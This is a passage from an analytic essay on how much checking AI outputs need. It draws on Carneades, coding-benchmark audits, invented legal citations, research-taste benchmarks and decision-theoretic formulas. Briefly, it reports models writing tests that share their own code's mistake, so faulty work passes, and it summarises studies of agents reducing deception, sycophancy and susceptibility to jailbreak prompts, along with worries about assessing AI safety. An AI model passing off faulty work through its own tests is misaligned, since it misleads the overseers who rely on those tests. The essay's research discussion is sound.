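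It is less certain how many of these programs are actually wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, examined 55 repairs that they had classed as wrong, nearly all because they failed the strengthened tests. For 32 of them, the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some test suites were so thin that incomplete programs passed, while others checked details that the task never mentioned, so correct programs failed. Yao and colleagues designed their audit to avoid this second fault, which makes their figure of one in three harder to dismiss, although AI agents decided what each task required.

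Maintainers may refuse a repair that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI repairs without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of those that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from untidy code to repairs that broke something else or didn't fix the bug. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68 percent of the human repairs that their projects had in fact adopted. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

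An AI reviewer that can read the code and run its own tests catches some of what the official tests miss. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67 percent of the 55 wrong repairs at its low effort setting and 45 percent at high. These rates include the 32 disputed repairs, some of which a sensible reviewer might well accept. Even so, two of the three researchers work for a firm whose product relies on AI review, so they had little reason to make such review look bad.

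### Tests with the same mistake

In all these studies, somebody other than the programmer wrote the tests. AI agents now often write tests for their own programs, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and its tests.

Suppose the shop asks its AI system to test the program that removes duplicate customers. The system already takes "duplicate" to mean "same name and address". It might create two records for a Thomas Reed at one address, with different dates of birth to show that the dates make no difference, and write a test that passes if only one record remains. The faulty program would pass, and the better program, which compares dates of birth, would fail because it keeps both records. The manager would then have what looks like strong evidence for the wrong program.

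*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports a case in which a model had to add support for default values for function inputs, both in named functions, such as `func f(a = 1)`, and in unnamed ones, such as `func (a = 1)`. The model's code handled only the unnamed form, and so did every test it wrote. The code failed both hidden test suites. After further training, the model based its tests on the request instead of on its code. It began with the named example from the task description, then tried variants that might prove its reading wrong.

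Even tests written from the request can be wrong if the model misreads it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from the task description alone, then ran the tests on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs for the same request.

| Model that wrote the tests | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that caught a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
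| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

Fable 5's test suites passed 87 percent of the wrong programs but only 56 percent of the correct ones. Taken at face value, a pass would count slightly against a program. One with an even chance of being correct beforehand would have about a 39 percent chance afterwards, since 0.559 / (0.559 + 0.870) ≈ 0.39. The same calculation gives 72 percent for GLM-5.2. The Fable 5 result is uncertain because the share of wrong programs its suites rejected, 13 percent, comes from only seven software projects and could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 percent. The figure for correct programs covers more projects. A suite can also reject a correct program over a trivial detail that the description left open. Still, none of the four models wrote tests that a manager could rely on alone.

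The shop would do better to get the expected results from a source other than the model. Someone who knows the customers could list twenty pairs of records and mark which pairs refer to the same person. A machine can then run every comparison without further help. It would still miss any mistake in the marks and any behaviour that the tests don't cover.

### A real case and what it supports

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a citation gives the parties' names and usually a volume and page. A program can look these up in a database of court decisions almost instantly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, heard by a federal court in New York in 2023, two lawyers relied on six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that the major legal databases held it. A search of those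 databases would have shown that the decisions did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It grew from about 120 decisions in May 2025 to more than 500 by that November. The database shows that many people skip a test that takes seconds, but it can't give an error rate. It includes only inventions that somebody noticed and a court discussed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

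Software can check that a cited case exists and compare the court, date and quoted words with the record. Commercial services also flag decisions that later courts have overruled. A citation can pass all these checks and still support the other side. Suppose a tenant's brief cites a real decision, with the right page, for the words "a landlord must restore heating within one day". In the decision, the sentence begins "The tenant contends that", and the court goes on to disagree, so the decision supports the landlord.

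In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues measured this kind of failure, among others, in legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real documents before they answer. Depending on the tool, between 17 and 33 percent of the answers were wrong or cited a source that didn't support them. Access to real cases was not enough to prevent these errors, though the tests date from 2024 and current tools may do better.

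A lookup can also reject a valid citation, because the database may lack a decision from last week or an unpublished one from a small court. A missing record is a reason to ask the court for a copy before accusing anyone of inventing the case.

The brief and the check can share a mistake here too. Publishers often print an editor's summary above a decision. If a model takes its rule from a summary that overstates the ruling, and a second model compares the brief with the same summary, the brief will pass the check although neither model has read the decision. An invented case can also get into the official record. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order because it relied on two decisions that did not exist. Anyone who later searched for those decisions by name could have found them cited in a real court order.

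The remedy in both situations is to find and read the full text of the cited decision. A program can find the text, but someone still has to decide whether a ruling about a boarding house applies to a rented flat.

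## Third degree where no machine test exists

No program can settle whether a ruling about a boarding house applies to a rented flat. People also ask AI systems which research project to fund, what a customer meant by an ambiguous request, how likely a strike is next month and whether to take a job in another city. They usually have to act before anyone can know how good the answer is. Similarly, Cicero mentions sowing crops, marrying and having children among the things people do with only plausible impressions to go on, and nobody can test a marriage beforehand.

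Half of the third degree is still possible without a machine test. Before a laboratory funds a proposal, someone can check the conditions of the judgment, such as whether the reviewer read the proposal properly, had enough time and knew the earlier work. But nobody can check the object of the judgment, because the research hasn't been done yet. The laboratory has to rely on the reviewer, so it needs to know how good the reviewer's judgment is.

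### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge AI safety research. A model reads two proposals and has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

They started from 93 real proposals and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question each might have answered. One question asked how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test had never thought of. The model then wrote dozens of new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering, largely by the same model, left three per question. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored these proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

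When two researchers who had not talked to each other compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49 percent, and it reached 68 percent only for judgments that a researcher had also marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, after discussion and with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs, and the scores of researchers outside the discussion matched an estimated 77 percent of the labels.

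The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent. None of the others did clearly better than guessing, though with so few pairs each score could be off by about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general progress in AI evidently had not carried over to this task.

Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but these models did worst on the kind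 of comparison people request when they ask a model which of two answers to a question is better.

The comparison with people is not quite fair. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments with each other, while the models had not. The reply conceded that "models perform worse than pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" might be a fairer conclusion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that Fable 5 had used little computation and had no web search.

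The filtering may also have made the task harder for models. Claude Opus 4.6 had already removed the proposals it judged weak, so the remaining differences in quality were mostly ones it had missed or misjudged. A model that scores 60 percent on these pairs might still be good at telling a sensible proposal from a hopeless one.

### What the experts' labels establish

A label in TASTE records which proposal a researcher preferred. Nobody has carried out both projects and compared the results, so the label may be wrong.

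The 77 percent agreement gives some idea of how often, but only with an added assumption. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the researcher who set the label and the one who checked it each identify it with probability a. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77,

which gives a ≈ 0.87. On this assumption the labels are right about 87 percent of the time, and a model that always recognised the better proposal would score 87 percent, not 100.

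The mistakes may well not be independent, because the ten researchers came from two organisations and probably read many of the same papers. If they all favoured a fashionable technique that later turned out to be useless, they could agree 77 percent of the time and be right no more often than chance. A model might also learn their tastes without learning to recognise good research. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked and judged the new proposals by those.

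Other benchmarks replace the expert's opinion with later events. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, the models matched the human communities in broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. This method avoids relying on a ten-minute opinion, but it measures whether models propose what researchers went on to do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

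*TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, on the theory that useful work is cited quickly because it helps others make progress. It measures this speed as the slope of a straight line fitted to the citation count over time. Citations at least come from people who have seen the finished work, but those people also follow fashions, and a wrong result can attract many citations from people correcting it.

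These measures are still useful to a laboratory that wants a model to do the first round of sorting for its researchers, because the model's job is then to predict what those researchers would prefer. They are much weaker evidence that the model could improve on the researchers.

### When somebody can keep score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) appeared in the same month as TASTE and reported far better results from AI agents working on safety. The agents tried to fix ten known failures of language models, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. Public benchmarks already measured these failures. The agents proposed new training methods and data, tested them on small models, looked at the scores and tried again.

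The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures without making the models less capable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The gap is the distance from the original score to a perfect one, so raising a score from 60 to 94 out of 100 closes 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85 percent. The comparison was uneven because the agents could test and revise their ideas many times and it uses their best ones. This repeated testing also makes the result relevant here, because an agent that can check a score doesn't need to know in advance which idea is good.

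The fixes also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had not merely found quirks of the tests they were using. A model might still deceive people in some way that none of the benchmarks provokes.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to judgment. In each of eight tasks from AI research, a model chose a series of experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code so that the model's programming skill would not affect the result. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though with eight tasks the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.4.

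Opus 5.5 could therefore choose experiments well when it saw each result before choosing the next experiment. Everyone in TasteVal, however, worked on a problem that somebody else had chosen. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that in political science the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A careful reader can often point to the flaw in a faulty design, but it is harder to say what is wrong with a dull question.

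Ordinary office work seems to show a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six held the top places on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

### Checking without an answer key

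Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether an output has properties that any right answer must have. A program can reject a hospital timetable that has a nurse working in two wards at once, even if nobody knows the best timetable. A model can check an argument for gaps, or confirm that a proposal names the data it would need. Such a checker, called a validator, can show that an output is bad, but passing it shows only that the output lacks the faults the validator looks for.

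For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (early 2026), Tony Feng and colleagues ran an AI system built on Google's Gemini on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Paul Erdős's questions. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean, so no kernel could check them. A validator built on the same kind of model read the proofs and discarded most of them, and mathematicians examined the rest.

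| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the AI validator passed | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly grade | 200 |
| Answers correct on some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Answers correct on the reading Erdős intended | 13 |

The validator saved the mathematicians from reading hundreds of bad proofs. But 137 of the 200 answers it passed were wrong, so a passed answer had only about a one in three chance of being correct. Later models are much better at mathematics and would presumably pass fewer wrong answers.

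The 50 answers between the last two rows failed in a different way, because their proofs were correct. Suppose a problem asks for infinitely many whole numbers with some property, and whoever copied it into the database forgot to exclude powers of 2, which have the property for a trivial reason. An answer that lists the powers of 2 is correct but worthless. A validator that checks answers against the written problem will pass it every time, and so would Lean's kernel if someone had translated the same wording. To notice the mistake, a person or a model has to ask why Erdős would have posed such an easy question.

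Even the 13 included several problems whose solutions were already in print. A proof can't show that it is new.

More intelligence doesn't automatically fix misreadings of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, drawn partly from other users' reports, but it suggests that a model can be good at solving problems without being as good at recognising which problem someone has in mind.

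For research proposals, a validator would look for faulty methods. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench to test whether models can do this before anyone spends money on the experiments. It contains 1,099 real proposals with labels derived from reviewers' opinions. For 327 of them, experts also gave a verdict based on the proposal alone. That second verdict matters because a validator also has only the proposal, and may not be able to detect a flaw that is obvious to someone who has seen the disappointing results.

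### A person reads it

The usual remedy is to have a person approve the output. This worked in the Erdős study, where mathematicians found the errors in 137 proofs that the AI validator had accepted and recognised that 50 more had answered the wrong question. They were specialists who took the time to follow each argument, and they had good reason to expect mistakes.

Other reviewers do worse. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half were offered sound advice, and the other half were offered advice with errors planted in three of the cases. The doctors offered the faulty advice scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others. Part of this difference comes from the lack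 of good advice on three cases rather than from deference to bad advice. Still, despite their recent training, the doctors did not catch enough of the errors to make up for them.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered short reasoning puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked without AI, while others could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Comparing the two groups separates the benefit of right AI answers from the harm of wrong ones. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even though it was often wrong. In a later experiment,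 payment for right answers and immediate feedback reduced the harm from wrong AI answers but didn't remove it.

If those two figures stayed the same however often the assistant was right, the assistant would improve people's overall accuracy if it was right on more than 37.5 percent of the puzzles, since 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Deferring to a fairly good machine can therefore be a sensible way to answer puzzles, but it is a poor way to review the machine's answers. A reviewer is useful only when the machine is wrong, and in those cases the people in this experiment did worse than if they had never seen its answer. A firm could reduce this problem by having the reviewer write down an answer before looking at the machine's, though that takes nearly as long as doing the work without the machine.

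Each of these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have counted the reviewers' mistakes. The reviewers could, in principle, have worked out the answers themselves. A reviewer of a research proposal or a ten-year forecast can't do that and would probably rely on the machine more, though this is a guess.

Reviewers can also misjudge an output because there is too much of it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which AI agents did long runs of safety research. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes with explanations full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens in general, but these researchers were reading work in their own field, which is about as favourable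 as human review usually gets.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, apply this worry to the largest decision such research might inform, whether the next generation of AI is safe to use. Someone would have to combine many findings into one estimate of the danger. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if each finding is sound and no AI agent is trying to deceive anyone, because the uncertainties are linked. The findings share assumptions and methods, the agents share the same training, and the human researchers share biases.

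If four experiments all use the same technique for detecting deception, and that technique doesn't work on a new model, all four will miss the deception, just as checkers that share a mistake all pass the same wrong output. A reviewer who checks the experiments one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them.

### How much could better judges fix?

The researchers' discussions in TASTE give a rough idea of how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of ability. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort the causes of disagreement in the transcripts. The remedies in the last column are inferred from those causes.

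| Why the researchers disagreed | Share | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One of them had misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Asking whoever posed the question |
| One of them didn't know about earlier work | 9% | A search of the literature |
| They had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new cases | 23% | Doing the research |
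| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | A decision about what matters more |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

The top four rows make up 37 percent of the disagreements. They are the kind of failure Sextus had in mind when he asked about dull eyesight and murky air, and a careful reader with enough time could remove nearly all of them. Current models can already help, since finding earlier work is mostly searching.

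Different expectations about the results are harder to resolve, but only because testing them takes money and time. The real proposals behind TASTE were for four months' work by one or two people, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. If the 50 proposals in the benchmark are of similar size, carrying them all out would take up to $3 million in computing and 200 to 400 months of researchers' time. The results could then replace many of the labels. But one attempt at each project would leave some doubt about whether a failure was due to the idea or to the people who tried it.

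That price may fall quickly. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts. The best models have doubled their performance roughly every three months since December 2025 by Sherburn's measure of computing saved. The doubling time is still more than 14 months by their final scores, so it is unclear whether progress has sped up. Either way, if agents can carry out a small version of a proposal overnight, a laboratory can test an idea that it now has to judge by reading.

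When projects remain too expensive to try, a laboratory can test the model that judges them. It could have the model rank this year's proposals, fund a few low-ranked ones as well as the top ones, and compare the results a year later. If it funded only the top ones, it would never learn whether the model had rejected something better. The sailor in Cicero's example relies on this kind of record when he trusts a good helmsman, since he can't test the voyage before he makes it.

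No record or experiment would settle the 21 percent of disagreements that came from different priorities. Two researchers can agree on all the probabilities and still choose differently between a proposal that would probably improve a current safety method slightly and one that has a slim chance of replacing the method altogether. A more capable model could identify their different priorities as the cause, but further reasoning could not show which priorities are correct unless there are discoverable facts about what people ought to value.

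Personal advice has the same difficulty and a second one. A woman who follows advice to take a job in another city never finds out how staying would have gone, so even years later she can't check whether the advice was right for her. Researchers could follow a thousand people who faced a similar choice and learn which option usually turned out better, but she might differ from them in ways that matter. She would also still have to decide how much a higher salary is worth to her compared with living near her parents.

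## How much checking an action needs

Some decisions, such as whether to move for a job, can't be tested beforehand. When a test is possible, someone still has to decide whether it is worth the trouble. According to Sextus, Carneades' rule for this was that people rely on a higher degree of plausibility when more depends on the matter, and on a lower one when they have less time.

### One witness or several

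Sextus explains the first part by comparing impressions to witnesses. In the translation that Walton and colleagues quote, people question one witness about a small matter and several about a greater one. When the matter is even more important, "we cross-question each of the witnesses on the testimony of the ...". Similarly, people rely on a merely plausible impression in everyday matters, an undiverted one in weightier matters, and a thoroughly tested one in matters that contribute to their happiness.

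Besides adding evidence, cross-questioning can show whether two witnesses who both describe a grey horse heard about it from the same neighbour. Asking each about the other's story is a good way to find out. This is the closest the ancient reports come to a test of whether impressions that agree are independent.

Sextus describes a man running from his enemies who comes to a ditch and has the impression that more of them are waiting there to ambush him. He turns aside without checking because he has no time.

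The two parts of the rule conflict here, since the man's life is at stake but he does hardly any checking. Cicero's traveller, who boards a ship for a voyage of four miles, also risks his life. He has a good crew and good weather, but he could spend a day inspecting the hull and doesn't. Both men seem sensible, so the right amount of checking must depend on how likely the impression is to be wrong and how much a further check would reveal, as well as on importance and time.

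### The rule in numbers

Carneades gave no formula, but elementary decision theory supplies one. Suppose an output has a chance p of being right. Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting pays when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

p > L / (L + B).

If the loss and the benefit are equal, the output needs a better than even chance of being right. If the loss is ten times the benefit, the chance needs to be above 91 percent, and if the loss is a tenth of the benefit, a chance just above 9 percent is enough.

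Turning aside takes the man at the ditch a few seconds and saves his life if there is an ambush, so he should do it even if he thinks the ditch is probably empty. This goes a little beyond Carneades, who has people follow impressions that appear true. Perhaps the man is following the impression that the ditch is dangerous, which can appear true even when an ambush seems unlikely. Walton and colleagues make a similar point about the coil in the dark room. A rope may well be the best explanation of what the man sees, but he can reasonably treat it as a snake to avoid the risk of a bite.

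A further check pays when the loss it averts is greater than the benefit it wrongly blocks plus its own cost:

gain = (1 − p) × c × L − p × f × B − k,

where c is the share of wrong outputs that the check catches, f is the share of right outputs that it blocks, and k is what it costs to run. Suppose an output has a 97 percent chance of being right and would bring a benefit of 1,000. A check that costs 20 catches 80 percent of wrong outputs and blocks 5 percent of right ones. Whether to use it depends on the loss:

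| | If L = 10,000 | If L = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averted (0.03 × 0.80 × L) | 240 | 12 |
| Benefit blocked (0.97 × 0.05 × 1,000) | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Cost of the check | 20 | 20 |
| Average gain from checking | 171.5 | −56.5 |

The check breaks even when L is about 2,850. Below that, the losses it prevents are smaller than the benefit it blocks plus the 20 it costs to run.

The cost of a check includes the cost of waiting for its result. If waiting adds another 200, the check loses money even when L is 10,000. The man at the ditch could die if he waited to check.

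The formula applies when the person would otherwise act without checking. If L is 50,000, acting is worthwhile only if the output has a better than 98 percent chance of being right, so at 97 percent the person should not act without a check. An output that passes the check has a 99.4 percent chance of being right, so checking first and acting only on a pass gains about 600 on average compared with doing nothing.

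The same arithmetic shows when to stop checking. With L at 10,000, a second check of the same quality would lose about 18 on an output that has already passed the first, because so few wrong outputs remain to be caught. With L at 50,000, it would gain about 190. Both figures assume that the two checks make independent errors. If they share mistakes, the second check is worth less.

Invented figures can also show why Cicero's traveller doesn't inspect the hull. Suppose his chance of drowning on a calm crossing is 1 in 10,000, and a day's inspection would halve it. The inspection then lowers his chance of drowning by 1 in 20,000. If he has forty years left to live, or 14,600 days, it gains him about 0.73 of a day on average but takes a full day. In a stormy season his life is no more at stake, but if his chance of drowning is 1 in 500, the same inspection would gain him more than 14 days.

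### When a mistake can't be undone

Suppose removing duplicate customer records would save the shop 1,000 in postage and staff time, and the AI system's program has a 97 percent chance of deleting only real duplicates. If the shop has a recent backup, a mistake costs about 500 in staff time to fix. Without a backup, the shop loses order histories, records of unpaid bills and perhaps some customers, which might cost 10,000. The program is equally likely to be wrong either way, but by the figures in the table, the check is worthwhile only without the backup.

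The backup is therefore an alternative to the check. It reduces the average loss by 0.03 × 9,500, or 285, before subtracting the cost of making it, while the check gains 171.5. The backup also never blocks a correct program.

If the shop can restore the records, it can run the program first and check afterwards, when the evidence is often better. The older Thomas Reed might phone to ask about his account, which would settle the question more clearly than reading the code would. If the deletion is permanent, his call comes too late. In the formula, c should include only errors caught in time to prevent the loss. A check made after a permanent deletion may find every error and still have a c of zero, so actions that can't be undone need checking beforehand.

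Many actions can be undone only for a while. If the father orders only at Christmas, nobody may notice the mistake until December, and by then the shop may have overwritten its backup. How long the shop should keep the old records depends on how long a mistake could go unnoticed.

Other actions can be undone only in part. If the program also emails each deleted customer to say the account is closed, restoring the database doesn't take back the emails. It would make sense to let the program find the duplicates and mark them as inactive with little checking, and to put the thorough check immediately before the emails and the deletion.

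### Systems that choose how much to check

An ordinary pipeline applies the same checks to everything. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead asks a language model whether a claim is true and uses two measurements to decide how much to search.

The first measurement is certainty, which is usually the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false". If these are 0.85 and 0.10, the certainty is 0.75. The second is consistency. The model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false, and another model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other. Suppose the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model has learned the right answer, its explanations will mention Canberra under either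 assumption, so the two sets agree. If each set instead supports the assumption it started from, the two sets contradict each other and the consistency score is low.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for the facts on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
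| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly until the evidence seems sufficient |

Combining the two measurements gave better calibrated confidence than asking the model how sure it was. On scientific claims, it cut the expected calibration error of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.235 to 0.129. The whole system also beat earlier fact-checkers in most comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score for false claims is high only if a system finds most of them and rarely calls a true claim false. On false claims that require combining facts from several articles, the system scored 0.76 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier system using the same model. On true claims of the same kind, it scored only 0.52, which was still the best result. With some other models, it did slightly worse than an earlier system on one type of claim.

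The system looks up only claims the model seems unsure about, which is reasonable if all mistakes are equally serious. But it treats a claim about a film's release date and a claim about a drug's safe dose the same way if they get the same two scores. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds between high and low based on the distribution of scores. A hospital could raise the thresholds for claims about doses, but someone would first have to identify those claims for the system. The first row of the table is also risky for widespread misconceptions, because a model can be certain and consistent about something false, and then the system never looks it up.

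Models can also check too much. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label each step that four open reasoning models wrote while solving mathematics problems. In many cases, a third or more of the steps were reflections on the model's own work. For one model, Qwen3-8B, between 40 and 58 percent of these reflections were rechecks, which go over an earlier result without trying a new approach. About 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks confirmed the result.

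All four models spent a larger share of their steps on reflection in the easiest set of problems than in the harder sets. That looks like the reverse of Carneades' rule, but the comparison is only of shares. Solutions to hard problems are usually longer, so the models may still have done more checking on those in total.

Rechecks can still be worthwhile when most of them only confirm the earlier result. A check that finds an error one time in ten is very useful if the error would have spoiled the answer and the check takes only a few lines. A better test is whether models do worse without the rechecks. Long and colleagues collected earlier rechecks and recorded whether each had corrected anything. When a model began a new recheck, their software looked up similar ones and, if most had corrected nothing, inserted a short message telling the model to move on. The models then wrote up to 20.3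 percent less text with about the same accuracy, and were slightly more accurate on some sets of problems.

Many of the rechecks were therefore unnecessary, and a record of past checks could identify them. In the formula, this record helps to estimate how much error a check is likely to catch. It doesn't measure the loss if an error gets through, which didn't matter in this experiment because all wrong answers to the mathematics problems counted the same. A recheck that has corrected one error in 200 uses is a waste of time on an exercise, but it might be well worth doing on the load calculation for a bridge.

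### A program named after Carneades

Lawyers have long required more proof when more is at stake. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) builds this practice into a computer program, usually called the Carneades Argumentation System. People enter statements and the arguments for and against them, and the program works out which statements are acceptable.

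An argument can have three types of premise. An ordinary premise needs support from the start. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then it needs support. An exception defeats the argument only if somebody shows that it applies.

These types let the system handle critical questions, which are the standard ways of challenging a familiar kind of argument. Suppose someone argues that a claim is true because an expert says so. The other side can ask whether the expert's claim rests on evidence, and asking alone suspends the argument until the question is answered. But to challenge the expert's reliability, the other side has to bring evidence, because it is easier to point to a past mistake than to prove that there have never been any. Critical questions serve roughly the same purpose as Sextus' questions about eyesight, distance and murky air.

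The manager's argument for running her program has the premise that records with the same name and address belong to one person. If the system treats this premise as an assumption, it accepts the argument as long as nobody questions the premise, which is how the father lost his account. If the system treats it as an ordinary premise, somebody has to support it before the argument counts. Treating it as an ordinary premise is clearly better for a deletion that can't be undone, although somebody still has to notice that the argument depends on it.

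Each statement also has its own proof standard. Gordon and colleagues define three, from the weakest to the strictest:

| Standard | What a statement needs |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for it whose premises hold |
| Best argument | An argument for it that is stronger than every argument against it |
| Dialectical validity | At least one argument for it whose premises hold, and none against it |

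They illustrate the difference with a killing. The accused pleads self-defence, and a witness says that the victim attacked with a knife. A second witness says that the accused had time to run away. If the two arguments are equally strong, the outcome depends on the standard applied. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to persuade the jury that it wasn't self-defence, so the murder charge fails. In a civil case about the same killing, on the same evidence, the accused has to persuade the court that it was self-defence, so the plea fails.

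The formula for acting gives a similar contrast. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be more than 91 percent sure before it convicts. In a civil dispute about money, wrongly finding for one side is about as bad as wrongly finding for the other, so anything over 50 percent is enough. Gordon and colleagues don't attach such figures to their standards or claim that their standards match the legal ones exactly.

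Walton and colleagues tested the system on the rope and the snake. The man is both the arguer and the audience to be persuaded. He first decides to jump because of an argument from danger. The coil's stillness then supports an argument that it isn't a snake, but the thought about winter defeats the premise that a snake would have moved, so the argument no longer counts. The test with the stick gives him a new argument that nothing defeats, and the system accepts that the coil isn't a snake.

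They found that the system's diagrams showed how the arguments fit together but not how the man moved from one to the next. More seriously, confidence in a conclusion didn't rise as arguments against it failed, so a conclusion that had survived ten objections could have the same status as one that nobody had ever challenged. The program is named after Carneades, but it left out the main difference between his first and third degrees, which is what an impression has survived.

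Walton and Gordon's *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic* describes a later version that partly fills the gap. It can treat several pieces of evidence as the premises of one argument, whose weight is the share of those premises that hold. The premises of the argument for a snake are that the coil looks like a snake, that it moved when the man jumped over it, and that it moved when he prodded it. Only the first holds, so the weight is 1/3. All three corresponding premises for a rope hold, so that argument has a weight of 1 and outweighs the argument for a snake.

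This gives stillness after the jump the same weight as stillness after the prod, although in winter the prod is much better evidence. The system allows other ways of weighing premises, but a person has to design them.

### Figures that somebody has to supply

The later version also includes a standard called beyond reasonable doubt. Among other conditions, the strongest argument against a conclusion must weigh less than some limit. If the limit is 0.4, the man can be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the coil is a rope, because the argument for a snake weighs only 0.33. If the limit is 0.3, he can't. A man about to pick the coil up with his bare hands might prefer 0.3, but the system can't get that preference from the arguments about ropes and snakes. Walton and Gordon leave the limit to the user. They also say that when people are deciding what to do, and not only what is true, the weighing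 must include risks and benefits.

In *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, which describes an early form of the model, Gordon and Walton assume that each statement already has a proof standard and say they don't address how it got one. In court, the law has usually set the standard, but a shop that uses an AI system has to set its own by deciding on L and B.

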